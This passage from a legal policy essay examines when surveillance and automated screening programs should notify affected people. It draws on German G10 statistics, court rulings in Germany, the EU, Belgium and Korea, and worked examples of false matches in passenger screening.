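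That operation hardly shows in the notification figures, where 95 per cent of cases came from the domestic service, the BfV. The number of suspects under surveillance fell by 5,630 between the first and second halves of 2022, yet the authorities reviewed only 566 suspects for notification in the whole year. The panel did not explain the gap. This may be because the duty to notify begins when an interception ends, and a service can drop thousands of people from an operation that continues. The 2022 figures are good evidence of how Germany treats people the BfV has watched, but not of how it treats the much larger number the BND has watched.

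Deferred cases can also be counted again in later years, so they make up a large part of every year's total. Counting only the cases closed in 2022 avoids this. That year, the authorities closed the interception cases of 397 people. They decided to notify 47 per cent, could not notify 36 per cent, and ruled out notification for 17 per cent. For data requests and phone-locating devices, they decided to notify 62 per cent of the 143 people whose cases they closed.

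If every year looked like 2022, a little under half of the people in interception cases would eventually get a notice. This estimate is rough, because the commission cannot choose final non-notification until five years have passed and the authorities may release the easier cases first. But it gives a fairer picture than the 16 per cent figure. On the same estimate, practical obstacles prevent notice in about twice as many cases as permanent secrecy does. A country that wants more people to hear about their surveillance should therefore look at how its services identify them as well as at its secrecy rules.

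Contacts, whom nobody suspected, are less likely than suspects to be told. Among people whose cases the authorities closed, 62 per cent of suspects and 39 per cent of contacts were due a notice. The panel did not say how many of the remaining contacts the authorities had failed to identify and how many they had decided never to tell. Failure to identify them seems the more likely reason, since a service will usually know less about a person who once lent a suspect a phone than about the suspect.

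### Search terms as an early form of automated match

The row with the smallest figures covers the kind of catchword search at issue in *Weber and Saravia*. Of the three kinds of surveillance in the table, this is the closest to an AI system that screens records. Section 5 of the G10 Act lets the BND use search terms to look for signs of certain dangers in international communications, on up to 20 per cent of a transmission route's capacity. A search term can be a word, such as the name of a piece of military equipment, or an identifier, such as a phone number. The BND may not use identifiers to target phone lines in Germany or those of Germans abroad. The G10 Commission decides whether the terms are permissible and necessary.

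In 2022 the interior ministry ordered searches with 2,726 terms, directed at terrorism, weapons proliferation and people smuggling. The searches picked out 543 communications, from which the BND wrote 22 reports. In the same year, the commission received notification cases concerning 16 people. The commission took note of the decision to notify four of them and agreed to defer notification for ten. The authorities could not notify the other two for practical reasons. The commission also heard about one person in records of communications data whom the BND could not identify. A separate power lets the BND search for a person in danger abroad, usually an abducted German. It led to one notification case, in which the commission agreed to defer notification.

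Section 12 requires notice of a search-term match only if the BND did not delete the personal data immediately. Like the erasure of police files under the Council of Europe's recommendation, this exception protects privacy but leaves people uninformed, and it hides most obvious mistakes. An analyst who sees at once that a search term has picked out a harmless conversation should delete it, and then nobody has to tell the people who were talking. Only matches that an analyst found worth keeping lead to a notification decision. We therefore cannot tell from the number of notices how often the search terms were wrong, which is one of the things notification might have helped to discover.

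The commission can review notifications properly partly because there are few of them. It meets monthly, and its members read the original files before they approve an interception. In 2022 the notification reviews for individual interceptions covered about 16 operations a month, and the search-term cases added little to that. Human reviewers could not do the same for a program that flags thousands of people unless a legislature gave them far more staff or let them decide on whole groups of matches at once.

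### How police figures differ

Police forces also intercept communications to avert dangers, and their records are in some ways more open. The federal government reported that the Bundeskriminalamt, the federal criminal police, carried out 15 such interceptions between May 2021 and April 2023 and 39 between May 2023 and April 2025. The intelligence services carried out far more, with 129 in the first half of 2022 and 122 in the second. The government disclosed that all the police interceptions concerned religiously motivated extremism, but in the same document it refused to give the equivalent information about the intelligence services.

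Die Linke asked for separate police figures for 2022 and 2023. The government could not supply them because the law requires the police to delete records of completed operations after a time, and the remaining files were incomplete. Deletion also makes it much harder for outsiders to check whether the police gave the required notice.

A document from the Thüringer Landtag, the parliament of the state of Thuringia, lists the reasons police there did not notify people in 31 cases involving one type of measure in 2023. In eleven cases, police had used the measure to look for a missing person who was later found dead. In three others, the person was still missing. Police had no address in two cases and had never carried out the measure in four. In the remaining eleven, they withheld notice to protect the interests of third parties.

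The police did not give continuing danger to an operation as the reason in any of these 31 cases. This does not show that German police are more open by habit, because a search for a missing person has little in common with counter-espionage. But a single count of everyone who received no notice can make an inability to notify people look like secrecy. The federal figures at least count people whom the authorities could not notify separately from those they chose not to notify.

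### The breakdowns that disappeared

The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium published the figures for 2022 in December 2024, and later figures have come out just as slowly. The Bundestag's *Beschränkung des Fernmeldegeheimnisses* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the services had carried out 147 individual interceptions in the first half of 2024, compared with 106 to 129 in each half-year from 2018 to 2022.

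The published reports have also become less detailed. In its reports for the years up to 2021, the panel showed how many interceptions concerned espionage, Islamism, left-wing extremism, right-wing extremism and other fields. The reports for 2022 and 2023 omit this breakdown and a chapter on the personal data the services had passed to other authorities. Die Linke asked the government for the missing numbers.

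In a letter of 30 June 2026, the government refused to provide the figures. It argued that the distribution of interceptions would show how the services divide their resources and attention, and that people in the fields concerned might then change how they communicate. It also said that figures on data sent abroad could damage the trust of foreign partners. It would not provide the numbers even in classified form, because it wanted as few people as possible to know them. It confirmed that the oversight panel still receives the breakdown by field every six months, and said it knew of no one pressing the panel to stop publishing it.

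The argument about resources has some merit, since a hostile intelligence service would like to know how much effort Germany puts into countering espionage. But the panel had published the same breakdown for each year from 2016 to 2021, and the government gave no example of resulting harm. An individual target would also learn very little from yearly totals for half a dozen broad fields.

The refusal did not extend to the notification totals, but it does make them harder to interpret. Withholding notice for many years is easier to justify when the person is a suspected foreign agent than when they belonged to a small political group that dissolved long ago. Without knowing how many interceptions fall into each field, outsiders cannot judge whether notice is deferred in two-thirds of cases because of the dangers involved or out of habitual caution. The commission and the panel may be able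 to judge, but the public has to rely on their assessment.

### The 2024 ruling and the 2026 reform

On 8 October 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court decided two complaints, pending since 2016, against the BND's search powers and other parts of the G10 Act. It held that the power to search international communications for cyber threats was incompatible with Article 10 of the Basic Law, which protects the secrecy of post and telecommunications. The court let the BND keep the power, on conditions, until the end of 2026 at the latest, and rejected the rest of the complaints. Sections 12 and 13 remained in force.

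The BND had stopped its cyber searches in March 2019, more than five years before the ruling. The complainants had challenged the powers themselves rather than a particular search, so their case did not depend on anyone receiving a notice. A fault in a surveillance law can therefore be found without notification, though in this case the process was slow.

Parliament used the deadline for a much larger reform. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, written for Reporters Without Borders, Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026) accepted that a reform was necessary but complained that the government had given them ten days to comment on a 707-page draft. The Bundestag passed an amended bill on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026).

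The change most directly relevant to notification is in who supervises the services. *Stellungnahme Entwurf Reform Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026), by the civil rights organisation GFF, explains that the draft centralised oversight in the Unabhängiger Kontrollrat (Independent Control Council). The Council already supervised the BND's interception of foreigners abroad, which lies outside the G10 Commission's remit. Hausding's *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026) reports that Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, told parliament that the reform would strengthen oversight. Clara Bünger of Die Linke said in the same debate that the reform would weaken it.

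For people awaiting a notice, the body's powers matter more than its name. The commission influenced whether people were notified because it had access to the files and because deferral beyond twelve months needs its consent. A council with both powers and a full-time staff could probably do the job better than a commission that meets once a month. If the council could only comment on deferrals, the decision would stay with the authorities that prefer not to notify.

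The reform also brings automated decisions into the services' work. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Offener Brief* (2026), an open letter from the digital rights group and more than twenty other organisations published on the eve of the vote, objected that the bill allowed the services to analyse large datasets with AI and to match faces and other biometric features against publicly available images. Their systems could also trigger countermeasures against a cyberattack before any human knew about it. The signatories warned that in a secretly declared emergency, the services would have much weaker duties to report and document what they did. The signatories wanted members of parliament to reject the bill, so their reading of it is hostile, and it refers to the text before the final vote.

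Section 12 as it stands would be hard to apply to a program that searches a database continuously. It ties notice to the end of an ordered interception, and all its time limits run from that day. Such a program may run without an order against any particular person, and its work on any one person may have no clear end. A duty to notify people of its matches would need a different starting point, such as the moment an official first acts on a match, and somebody would have to record that moment.

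## When secrecy justifies delay or silence

The G10 Act lets authorities defer notice on two grounds: danger to the purpose of an interception and wider harm to the state. These grounds cover several secrecy interests, which protect different things and last for different lengths of time. A notice can disclose that an authority made a decision, the reasons for it, or the method behind it. A driver like Alek Schott might learn that the Border Patrol had asked a deputy to stop him, that it did so because he had spent a night in a hotel near the border, or that a program flags certain patterns of short trips. If the agency only needs to protect the program, it can still tell him about the request, unless the request alone would reveal the program.

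| Interest | How long it lasts | What it can justify hiding |
|---|---|---|
| A running investigation | Until it and any linked investigations close | The fact, and with it everything else |
| An informant's safety | Possibly the informant's lifetime | Grounds that point to the informant, sometimes the fact |
| A foreign partner's trust | As long as the partner objects | Where the information came from |
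| A technical method | Until the authority drops it or it becomes public | The method, and grounds that reveal it |
| Another person's reputation | Years, though the harm usually fades | That person's identity |
| Fear of evasion | As long as the criterion still works | The criterion, and the fact if people can compare notices |

### Investigations, sources and reputations

An ongoing investigation is the best reason to withhold notice entirely. A suspect who learns of it can destroy evidence, flee or warn others, and even a letter without an explanation is enough to prompt that. But this reason normally ends with the investigation. South Korea's interception law ties notice to a formal decision. In the translation held by CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law, police must write to the person within 30 days of deciding, for example, not to send a case to prosecutors. The letter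 discloses the interception, the agency responsible and the period covered. Suspending the investigation does not start the 30 days, so police can delay the letter by suspending a case instead of closing it.

Informants need protection for much longer. Merely disclosing that surveillance took place can expose an informant if only one person could have told the authorities where to look. This matters less for automated matches, such as those from a license plate reader, because there is no informant to retaliate against. It still applies when the data a program uses includes a tip from a person.

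Technical methods are often less secret than the authorities suggest. Everyone knows that police tap phones, so a letter about a tap discloses little about how tapping works. In 2026, the German federal government rejected a similar argument from Die Linke that people under observation expect surveillance anyway. It added that even if some targets did know about their own surveillance, the services would still need to protect their methods in general. That seems right, but it also supports notice. If a target's knowledge and the secrecy of the method are separate matters, an authority can tell the target about the surveillance without revealing the method.

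Belgium's intelligence services try this kind of separation when they want to help prosecutors. In the case before the Cour constitutionnelle (2011), the government explained that if intelligence points to a crime, the head of a supervisory commission writes an unclassified report for the prosecutor, while the underlying recordings remain confidential. The lawyers who brought the case objected that such a report only refers to the information without containing it. They disagreed with the government about how much a report can leave out before the defence can no longer use it, and a notice to someone flagged by a program raises the same problem.

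One reason to withhold notice is to protect the reputation of someone other than the recipient. Diana Alonso Blas, the data protection officer at Eurojust, the EU agency through which prosecutors cooperate, argued that telling a suspect's contacts could badly damage the suspect's reputation, even if the investigation led nowhere. De Hert and Boehm replied that this would rule out notice precisely where the suspect was innocent, and that agencies would then never have to fear a review. Their reply goes too far, since a worry about what contacts might think is no reason to withhold notice from the suspect. But contacts have their own complaint, because the authority listened to them too. It could tell them that it had intercepted some of their calls between two dates without naming the person whose phone it had tapped, although some of them would guess who it was.

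An automated match often rests on the notified person's own travel or bank records, in which case secrecy protects no one else's reputation. But if a program flags people for their links to others, explaining the grounds for a match may require naming someone else, such as the person who received a suspicious payment. Even then, the notice can disclose that there was a match without naming anyone else.

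### What smugglers could learn from other people's letters

With evasion, the danger comes from people other than the recipient. For example, a letter to an innocent driver might help a smuggler the driver has never met.

The German federal government refused to break down its interception figures by field, arguing that facts that are harmless separately can be harmful when pieced together. The same argument can be made against sending letters notifying individuals.

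The argument for delay or silence is stronger for automated matches than for wiretaps. A letter about a wiretap reveals that somebody suspected the recipient, for reasons that may apply to nobody else. A matching program applies the same rule to everyone, so each letter about a match reveals another result of that rule. Anyone who collected enough letters and knew what each recipient had done could begin to reconstruct the rule.

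Smugglers could also use trial runs to work out the rule, even if the letters gave no reasons. Suppose a group has narrowed the rule down to 1,000 possibilities. If every match led to a prompt letter, and the absence of a letter reliably meant no match, each well-chosen trip could eliminate half of the remaining possibilities. Ten trips would then be enough to identify the rule, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

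Delay makes the test harder but still possible. Suppose that 16 per cent of matched drivers receive a letter within a year, the share of people whom the German authorities decided to notify in the interception cases they reviewed in 2022. A smuggler who put the chance of a match at 50 per cent before the trip would still put it at about 46 per cent after a year without a letter (0.42 ÷ 0.92), so he would learn almost nothing. A letter would confirm a match, however, and the group could expect one for roughly every six matched trips. The group would need to make many more trips and wait much longer, and by then the agency might have changed the rule.

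How much a letter reveals also depends on what the match led to. Smugglers already notice when deputies stop their drivers, and they can vary routes and compare results without a letter. They would learn from the letter only that the stop was not a coincidence. If a match leads to quiet observation, a letter would reveal something they could not have seen for themselves, so the case for a long delay is stronger.

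How much disclosure helps people evade a test also depends on the test's criterion. A tax office that compares declared income with bank records loses little if people find out, since they can escape the comparison only by declaring the money or going to some trouble to hide it. A test based on a driver's route is easier to evade, because the driver can change route for the price of some petrol. Criteria that are this easy to avoid often have little to do with the offence itself, so innocent people are also likely to meet them. Some do work well until smugglers hear of them, so an agency may be right that disclosure would help people evade its test. But an agency that argues this is admitting that its test depends on something people can easily change, which is a reason for someone outside the agency to check how many innocent people the test catches.

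### A search that never ends

The G10 Act's time limits for notice start when an interception ends, but a plate-reading network or a fraud model may run for years without a break. The operator of either could argue that notice is never due.

Belgium's government has made a similar argument about spies. Defending a 2017 law on the intelligence services, it wrote that foreign espionage is permanent, with one agent relieving another, so an investigation into it is "always active". The argument appears in *Arrest nr. 41/2019* (2019), a later judgment of the same constitutional court, called the Grondwettelijk Hof in Dutch. The court struck down the law's rule on notice but did not say when such an investigation ends.

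The argument does not hold for software, because a program can keep running after its action against one person has ended. Wiretapping also continues as a practice, yet Germany ties its duty to notify to each interception. A match can end when deputies search a truck and find nothing, for example, or when an analyst looks at a record and dismisses it. According to De Hert and Boehm, the duty to notify in German criminal procedure already covers computerised profile searches, so notice after a search for patterns is not new.

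Notice is harder to time when a program scores the same people every day, because no run is obviously the last. Under an older Belgian rule, from a 2010 law, people could receive notice on request only if five years had passed since the surveillance and the service had collected no new data about them in that time. A commuter whose car passed a plate reader every morning could never meet the second condition.

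Counting from the match, or from an official's first action on it, would avoid this, as long as each new match has its own date and does not postpone notice of an older one. The authority could still claim that an investigation was running, but it would have to claim this about a particular person. Continuous use of the rule would then justify protecting it for as long as the program relied on it, but would not by itself justify hiding every match the rule had ever produced.

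Workload is the more practical objection. The Belgian government told parliament that an active duty to notify people would require daily checks of the files, which was unworkable given the services' priorities. Even if an outside body sent the letters, an intelligence officer would still have to read the whole file to make sure a letter did no harm. The court did not discuss this objection when it annulled the rule. Software can flag each case on its due date, which removes part of the work, but somebody still has to judge whether a letter would expose an informant.

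### Notice without reasons, and dates that expire

The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Request for Communications Data by Investigative Agencies* (2022) usefully lists alternatives to silence. Korean investigators could ask phone companies, without a warrant, for a customer's name, address, phone number, resident registration number, user ID and subscription dates. The court rejected objections that the law required no warrant, was unclearly worded and allowed excessive intrusion. It found the law unconstitutional solely because people were not notified afterwards, which denied them due process. The Strasbourg court has not gone that far in any of the cases described earlier.

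The Korean judges accepted that warning people in advance could spoil an investigation. For the period afterwards they described several ways to limit the harm:

- The law could make an exception where there are objective reasons to expect someone to flee or destroy evidence.
- It could set a fixed period for notice, and let that period run from the end of the investigation where secrecy requires it.
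- It could let investigators disclose the request without its specific reason, if the reason would infringe somebody else's rights.

Telling people only that a decision was made, without the grounds, deals with most worries about reputation and many about methods, but it gives them little to work with. In its 2019 judgment, Belgium's Constitutional Court said the purpose of notice was to tell people that an intelligence service had watched them and why, so that they could challenge the surveillance in court with knowledge of the facts. One compromise would be to disclose the fact early and the grounds once the reason for protecting them has passed.

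Deadlines for going to court could undo that compromise. Five of the Korean complainants had learned from their phone companies that their data had been handed over, and the court dismissed their claims because they then waited more than 90 days to file. It excused other people's delay because nobody had told them. A bare notice could likewise start the time limit before the recipient has anything to argue, so the limit should start only when the recipient receives the grounds.

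Time limits can also work against the person. Germany lets the authorities defer notice on their own for twelve months, after which they need outside consent. Sweden's signals intelligence law, as the Strasbourg judges described it in *Centrum för rättvisa*, required the agency to inform a person within a month of the end of a mission, unless secrecy justified a delay. But if secrecy still prevented notice after a year, the duty lapsed. An agency that preferred not to tell people only had to maintain its reasons for secrecy for twelve months, which helps explain why the Swedish agency had apparently never told anyone.

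### Who decides, and what happens if nobody acts

Secrecy rules differ most in who must act. Some require an official to get permission to withhold notice, while others allow silence until the affected person asks, a prosecutor needs the evidence or a supervisor finds a mistake.

| Rule | Who can prolong silence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| US Wiretap Act | A judge | Notice within 90 days |
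| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | The government, by not using the evidence | Silence |
| Britain | The authority | Silence |
| Sweden's signals law | The agency | Silence |
| Belgium's 2017 law, since annulled | The head of the service | Silence |
| Belgium after the 2019 ruling | Left to parliament | Notice is due once harmless |
| South Korea after the 2022 ruling | Left to parliament | Notice is due after the event |

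The US Wiretap Act of 1968, which covers criminal investigations, requires notice after a wiretap unless the government justifies a delay. A judge must have a notice served on the people named in the order within 90 days after the interception ends, and can include other people whose conversations the police recorded. The notice gives the dates and states whether investigators intercepted anything, but it need not give reasons. To postpone it, the government must show the judge good cause, which it can do without the target present. Recipients can ask to see parts of the recordings and the application, and the judge decides how much to show them.

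The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 has a much narrower notice requirement. The government generally has to notify people only if it intends to use evidence from the surveillance against them in a trial or other proceeding. Someone who is never charged normally hears nothing, however long ago the surveillance ended. As an exception, if a judge later refuses to approve emergency surveillance, the Americans named in the application must be notified unless a judge waives the requirement. Otherwise, the government controls who gets notice by choosing which evidence to use. A system that only produces leads, like the one behind the Border Patrol's tips to local deputies, would rarely trigger such a rule.

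Britain's policy of neither confirming nor denying surveillance keeps secret, indefinitely, whether a person was watched. The policy must also cover people who were never watched, because if an agency reassured all of them, anyone it didn't reassure could infer that they had been watched. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 added a limited exception, which requires the commissioner who oversees surveillance to tell a person about a serious error that caused them significant harm, if disclosure is in the public interest. Someone must first discover the error, as under Bulgaria's rule.

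Belgium tried twice to limit notice of surveillance to people who asked for it. In 2011 its constitutional court accepted that people could have a right to ask, and did not require notice in every case. But it held that the intelligence services must also inform people on their own initiative, as soon as the commission supervising their more intrusive methods judged that this would not endanger the purpose of the surveillance.

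The government's first draft of a new law contained no duty to notify. After its official advisers criticised the draft, the government again proposed notice on request, but lengthened the waiting period from five years to ten. The rule covered only secret searches, opened post and intercepted communications. The head of the intelligence service, who had authorised the surveillance, decided whether to answer. A person received the same refusal whether the service had never watched them or had watched them and wanted to keep it secret. The justice minister told parliament that it seemed strange to inform dangerous people, after ten years, that the services regarded them as dangerous.

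The Liga voor Mensenrechten, a Flemish human rights group, challenged the law, and the Grondwettelijk Hof struck the rule down in 2019. The court considered an intrusion more serious when the person does not know about it. It said a right to ask left access to a court "purely theoretical", because someone who suspects nothing is unlikely to keep asking whether a service watched them more than ten years ago. It told parliament to create a duty to notify people without being asked, and to choose the body that would do so. It noted that national courts may protect rights more strongly than the Strasbourg court does, so its ruling does not necessarily mean that every Council of Europe member has the same obligation.

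For similar reasons, the Korean judges rejected a right to ask. Phone customers could find out about requests made during the previous year, but most had no reason to suspect any, and the stated ground was usually just the number of the relevant article of the law. *Open Net applauds the revision of the Telecommunications Business Act*, by the digital rights group Open Net Korea (2024), reports that parliament amended the law on 19 December 2023 to require notice. The group also wanted the law to require a court's permission in advance. The official English index of the amended act, published by the legislation institute KLRI (2023), lists separate articles on the notice, an agency service for sending it, and supervision of that service.

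### Two cases at the extremes

Silence is easiest to defend for a program that looks for foreign agents and flags very few people. Suppose it finds one member of a network. From any letter to that person, even one without reasons, the agent's employers would learn that the authorities had a way to detect their agents, and they could warn the others. Waiting ten years might not help if new agents still worked in the same way. The flagged person would gain little from a court that could not see the file, but a tribunal with access to it could examine the match without telling anyone. An outside body could reasonably permit silence while the method remained in use, provided it reviewed the file periodically.

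At the other extreme, deputies stop a driver because a program flagged him, search him, and send him home. He already knows about the stop. If no investigation of him is still running and no informant was involved, the agency has only the program's criterion left to protect, and a letter saying that federal agents asked for the stop would not describe that criterion. Smugglers might collect such letters to work it out, but they can already see when their own drivers are stopped. Delaying the letters by some months would reduce what they add to that knowledge.

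Outsiders cannot tell whether an agency is staying silent to protect its surveillance of a spy network or to hide an embarrassing error, because it would give them the same answer in either case. An official who wants to stay silent should therefore have to persuade someone with access to the file that the silence is justified, and do so again when the permission expires.

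## Who counts as affected when an algorithm screens everyone

A wiretap order names a person or at least a phone line, so the authority knows from the start whom it may later have to notify, but a screening program has no named target. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* records that in 2024 Germany screened the booking data of about 153 million air passengers for wanted people and suspicious travel patterns. Nobody would propose notifying all of them, but notifying only those whom officers stopped would hide many of the program's mistakes. A duty to notify therefore needs a trigger, an event after which the authority must notify a particular person.

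### Scanned, matched, looked at or treated differently

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that automated police data analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police analyse, including people who have given them no grounds for suspicion. The case concerned police powers in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse had bought software from the American company Palantir that linked previously separate police databases and could draw on data from phone surveillance and seized phones. Officers used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the group behind the case, called people caught up in the analysis without being suspected "by-catch" and objected that the law left the consequences for them unclear.

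The judges gave less weight to a scan that finds nothing, because the comparison takes seconds and the police do nothing further. The European Commission (2020) similarly noted in its review of air passenger screening that the vast majority of passengers produce no match, so officials do not look at their data again. Recipients of a letter about such a scan would learn only that the program had read their record, and a public announcement can inform them of that at lower cost.

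A match is the first event that separates one person from the rest, and software can log when it happens. But "match" is ambiguous. In EU passenger screening, "hit" can mean the program's result and "match" a result that an official has confirmed as needing action. A duty to notify people only of confirmed results would leave out everyone the program flagged but an official cleared.

Where officials examine only some matches, a more selective trigger is to count people as affected once an official examines their match. The digest by the European Court of Human Rights shows why this examination matters for journalists. An analyst who reads a journalist's intercepted messages could identify a source, even if the system picked up the messages by accident. Once it is apparent that the messages contain confidential journalistic material, only a judge or a similar independent body may allow the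 analyst to keep examining them. But this trigger misses people affected by a program that acts without any official, for instance by blocking a payment.

Being treated differently usually matters most to the person screened, but they may not notice it. According to heise's *BKA*, a German news report, passenger screening in 2024 led to 1,525 arrests, which the travellers almost certainly noticed, and to action on 2,363 alerts for police observation or covert surveillance. In another 67,059 cases the search concerned an object rather than a person, and nobody evaluated what officers did next. A duty to notify triggered by different treatment could not be applied to those cases, because nobody had established whether such treatment took place.

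### A million people and 1,100 matches

Suppose a program screens one million people, 100 of whom are smugglers. It detects 99 per cent of the smugglers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 smugglers and about 1,000 innocent people. About 91 per cent of the people it flags are innocent, because there are so many more innocent people than smugglers.

Such a program can still be useful. A matched person is about 900 times as likely to be a smuggler as someone picked at random (9 per cent compared with 0.01 per cent). But the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for even half the matches to be right.

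Now suppose officials review every match, dismiss nine in ten of the false ones and keep all the true ones. They act on about 200 people, half of them innocent. The number of letters then depends heavily on which event triggers them.

| Trigger | Letters | Who hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Being scanned | 1,000,000 | Nobody |
| Being matched | About 1,100 | People the program passed over |
| Being looked at by an official | About 1,100 | The same people, plus anyone the program acts against on its own |
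| Being treated differently | About 200 | Also the 900 or so people whom officials cleared |

Real screening produces errors on a similar scale. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) examined the EU's system for screening air passengers in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). EU law requires airlines to send the authorities booking data for everyone who flies into or out of the EU, including itineraries, payment details and contact information. Programs compare these data with databases of wanted people and objects, or with criteria officials set in advance. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people the programs flagged were false matches.

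Part of the reason is that nobody has verified the data. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports that programs confuse people with similar names, and that booking data often lack a date of birth. In 2024, checking passengers against databases produced 207,409 initial matches in Germany, or about 1.4 per thousand passengers. After review, officials passed about 90,000 of them on to the border authorities. That is a much larger share than the EU figure would suggest, but the matches passed on were not necessarily correct.

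The CJEU did not think the errors made the system unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, since the system had already identified some dangerous passengers. But the judges said its suitability depended on officials checking the matches properly. Officials must not pass on a match unless the checks give them reasonable grounds for suspicion.

Even a match that an official dismisses can justify a letter, because false matches do not fall on people at random. A woman who shares a name with a wanted person could match on every flight, and each time her journey would depend on an official spotting the mistake. A single letter after, say, the third dismissed match would let her supply her date of birth and stop the false matches. If people are notified only when they are treated differently, she will not learn of the problem until an official misses the mistake.

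### The EU's two-tier rule

The CJEU has chosen a trigger for one kind of screening. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided in October 2020, it considered a French law under which telecommunications companies could be made to run automated searches of traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. Traffic data show who communicated with whom and when, but not what they said. Paragraph 191 of the judgment sets out two duties:

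- The authority must publish general information about the analysis. It does not have to inform individually everyone whose data the program reads.
- If somebody's data match the approved search parameters, and the authority identifies that person in order to analyse their data in greater depth, it must notify the person individually. It can wait until doing so would no longer jeopardise its work.

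A person whose data produces a match therefore counts as affected only if the authority also identifies them in order to examine them more closely. This rule is sensible for phone data, where a match may be only a phone number. Without it, the authority would have to identify people it has no interest in just to notify them.

The two duties also support different challenges. Published information lets people challenge the system as a whole, as the complainants did in the German police case. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's power to use such analysis as a precaution against future crimes, even though Hamburg had never used it. People can learn that they have a particular match to dispute only through individual notice.

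The rule fits less well when a match leads straight to action. Suppose a deputy searches a driver solely because of a match, before anyone has looked further into his records. If the EU rule applied, its wording would not clearly require a letter, because nobody had identified the driver in order to analyse his data. Yet the search affects him more than someone whose records an analyst studied for ten minutes and put aside. A better rule would require notice after a closer examination of an identified person or any action taken because of the match, whichever comes first.

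It's also unclear how the rule would apply to air passengers. Their data include names from the start, so identifying people excludes nobody, and officials must review every match. In its 2022 ruling, the CJEU observed that false matches lead to "a careful analysis" of the passenger's data. That sounds a lot like the closer look that triggers individual notice for phone data. If so, Germany's database searches alone could have required up to 207,409 letters in 2024, although one passenger may account for several matches. That maximum is about 180 times the number of interception cases that German authorities reviewed for notification in 2022.

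However, the CJEU's safeguards for automated passenger screening do not include a duty to write to each matched person. When authorities act on a match, they must make sure that the person can understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court, though they do not necessarily have to reveal the criteria at that stage. If the person sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the person unless state security is at stake. These safeguards do not help travellers whom officers flagged and then cleared without telling them.

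The German judges did not settle the matter either. They held that this kind of analysis requires rules on transparency and legal protection, but did not examine whether the rules in Hesse and Hamburg were good enough, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail.

The Federal Constitutional Court did require a partial substitute for notice. Normally, courts gradually work out what a vaguely worded police power allows as people sue over its use, but secrecy prevents that here. The court therefore said that where parliament leaves the details to the authorities, it must require the authorities to set general criteria, document them reliably and publish them. Officers must also explain in writing, in each case, why they are analysing particular datasets to prevent particular crimes. Data protection officers can then check the explanations, if necessary by random sampling.

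### Programs that change their own criteria

Both courts worried about self-learning systems but reached different conclusions. The CJEU pointed out that the passenger rules use the term "pre-determined" criteria. In its view, this excludes software that can change its criteria, or their weighting, without human intervention or review. If nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the official reviewing the match cannot check the reason for it. The passenger may also be unable to show that the result was discriminatory, and so may lose the right to an effective remedy.

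In Germany, police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. A law that allows analysis before there is any identifiable danger, and relies on limits to the method to justify this, must itself rule out self-learning systems. The Federal Constitutional Court added that even software with fixed rules can be too complicated for the police or the people affected to follow.

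That remark points to a gap in the CJEU's approach. A developer can train a model once, freeze it, and have officials approve it before use. Such a model does not change its own criteria, so it arguably falls outside the prohibition, but it may be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. The judges' reasoning about remedies would still apply to it, although an outside expert could at least test a stable, approved version.

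### People the program passes over

Scanning is the only individual trigger that covers people whom a program should have picked out but didn't. A smuggler whom a police program misses has no complaint, but someone who would have benefited from being picked may have one. For example, a city might use a model to find households that qualify for help with heating costs and send officials only to the households it finds. A family that the model misses gets no visit and no refusal, and may not know that help was available.

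The authority cannot write to such families, because it does not know which ones they are. A random check is unlikely to find them either. Suppose the program in the earlier example were looking for 100 families in need and detected only 60. The other 40 would be among nearly 999,000 unmatched people, and a random check of 10,000 would on average find fewer than one. The families know far more about their circumstances than the authority does, so a public announcement that the program exists, who should qualify and how to ask for a visit would help them more than any duty to notify people of matches. The EU's first tier, general publication, is therefore the more useful one here.

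### Patterns that no single letter shows

An individual letter is also poor evidence of discrimination. Suppose 100,000 of the million people belong to a minority. The program wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of them, or 400 people, and about 0.07 per cent of everyone else, or 600 people. The overall false alarm rate is still 0.1 per cent. A recipient who sees only their own letter cannot know that the minority makes up a tenth of the population but receives two-fifths of the false matches.

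The CJEU forbids even neutrally worded criteria if they put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Criteria can easily have this effect. The European Commission reported that authorities look for passengers who book through travel agencies known to be used by traffickers, or who choose routes that are longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would normally take. If one community relies on a few such agencies to book visits to relatives, its members will match the criteria more often. Names that have several spellings in the Latin alphabet probably cause a similar problem.

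Authorities may find it hard to detect the pattern in their own records. EU law prohibits them from processing passenger data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or certain other sensitive characteristics, and national authorities told the Commission that their systems filter such data out. The Commission presented this as a protection, since nobody can build a criterion from data the system doesn't hold. But the filtering also makes it harder to count how many false matches each group receives. An outside researcher could test the program with invented passengers who differ only in name or travel agency. Recipients could also pool their letters through a campaign group, though smugglers could learn something from a published collection.

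Some people are affected through someone else. In the Commission's example, a ticket bought with a suspected trafficker's credit card may draw attention to a passenger the police know nothing about. Software like Hesse's goes further by searching for relationships between people. A neighbour's phone number might connect two suspects without making the neighbour a suspect. It seems reasonable to treat the neighbour as merely scanned until an official opens their record or acts on it. Otherwise each match could require letters to a whole circle of acquaintances, and some would reveal police interest in the suspect.

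### Finding people in order to tell them

Authorities can object that notifying people invades their privacy further. An official who has only a phone number or a number plate has to find out the person's name and address, which nobody had needed before, in order to write to them. This objection is decisive for people whom a program has scanned and ignored, because searching for their addresses would intrude on them more than the scan did.

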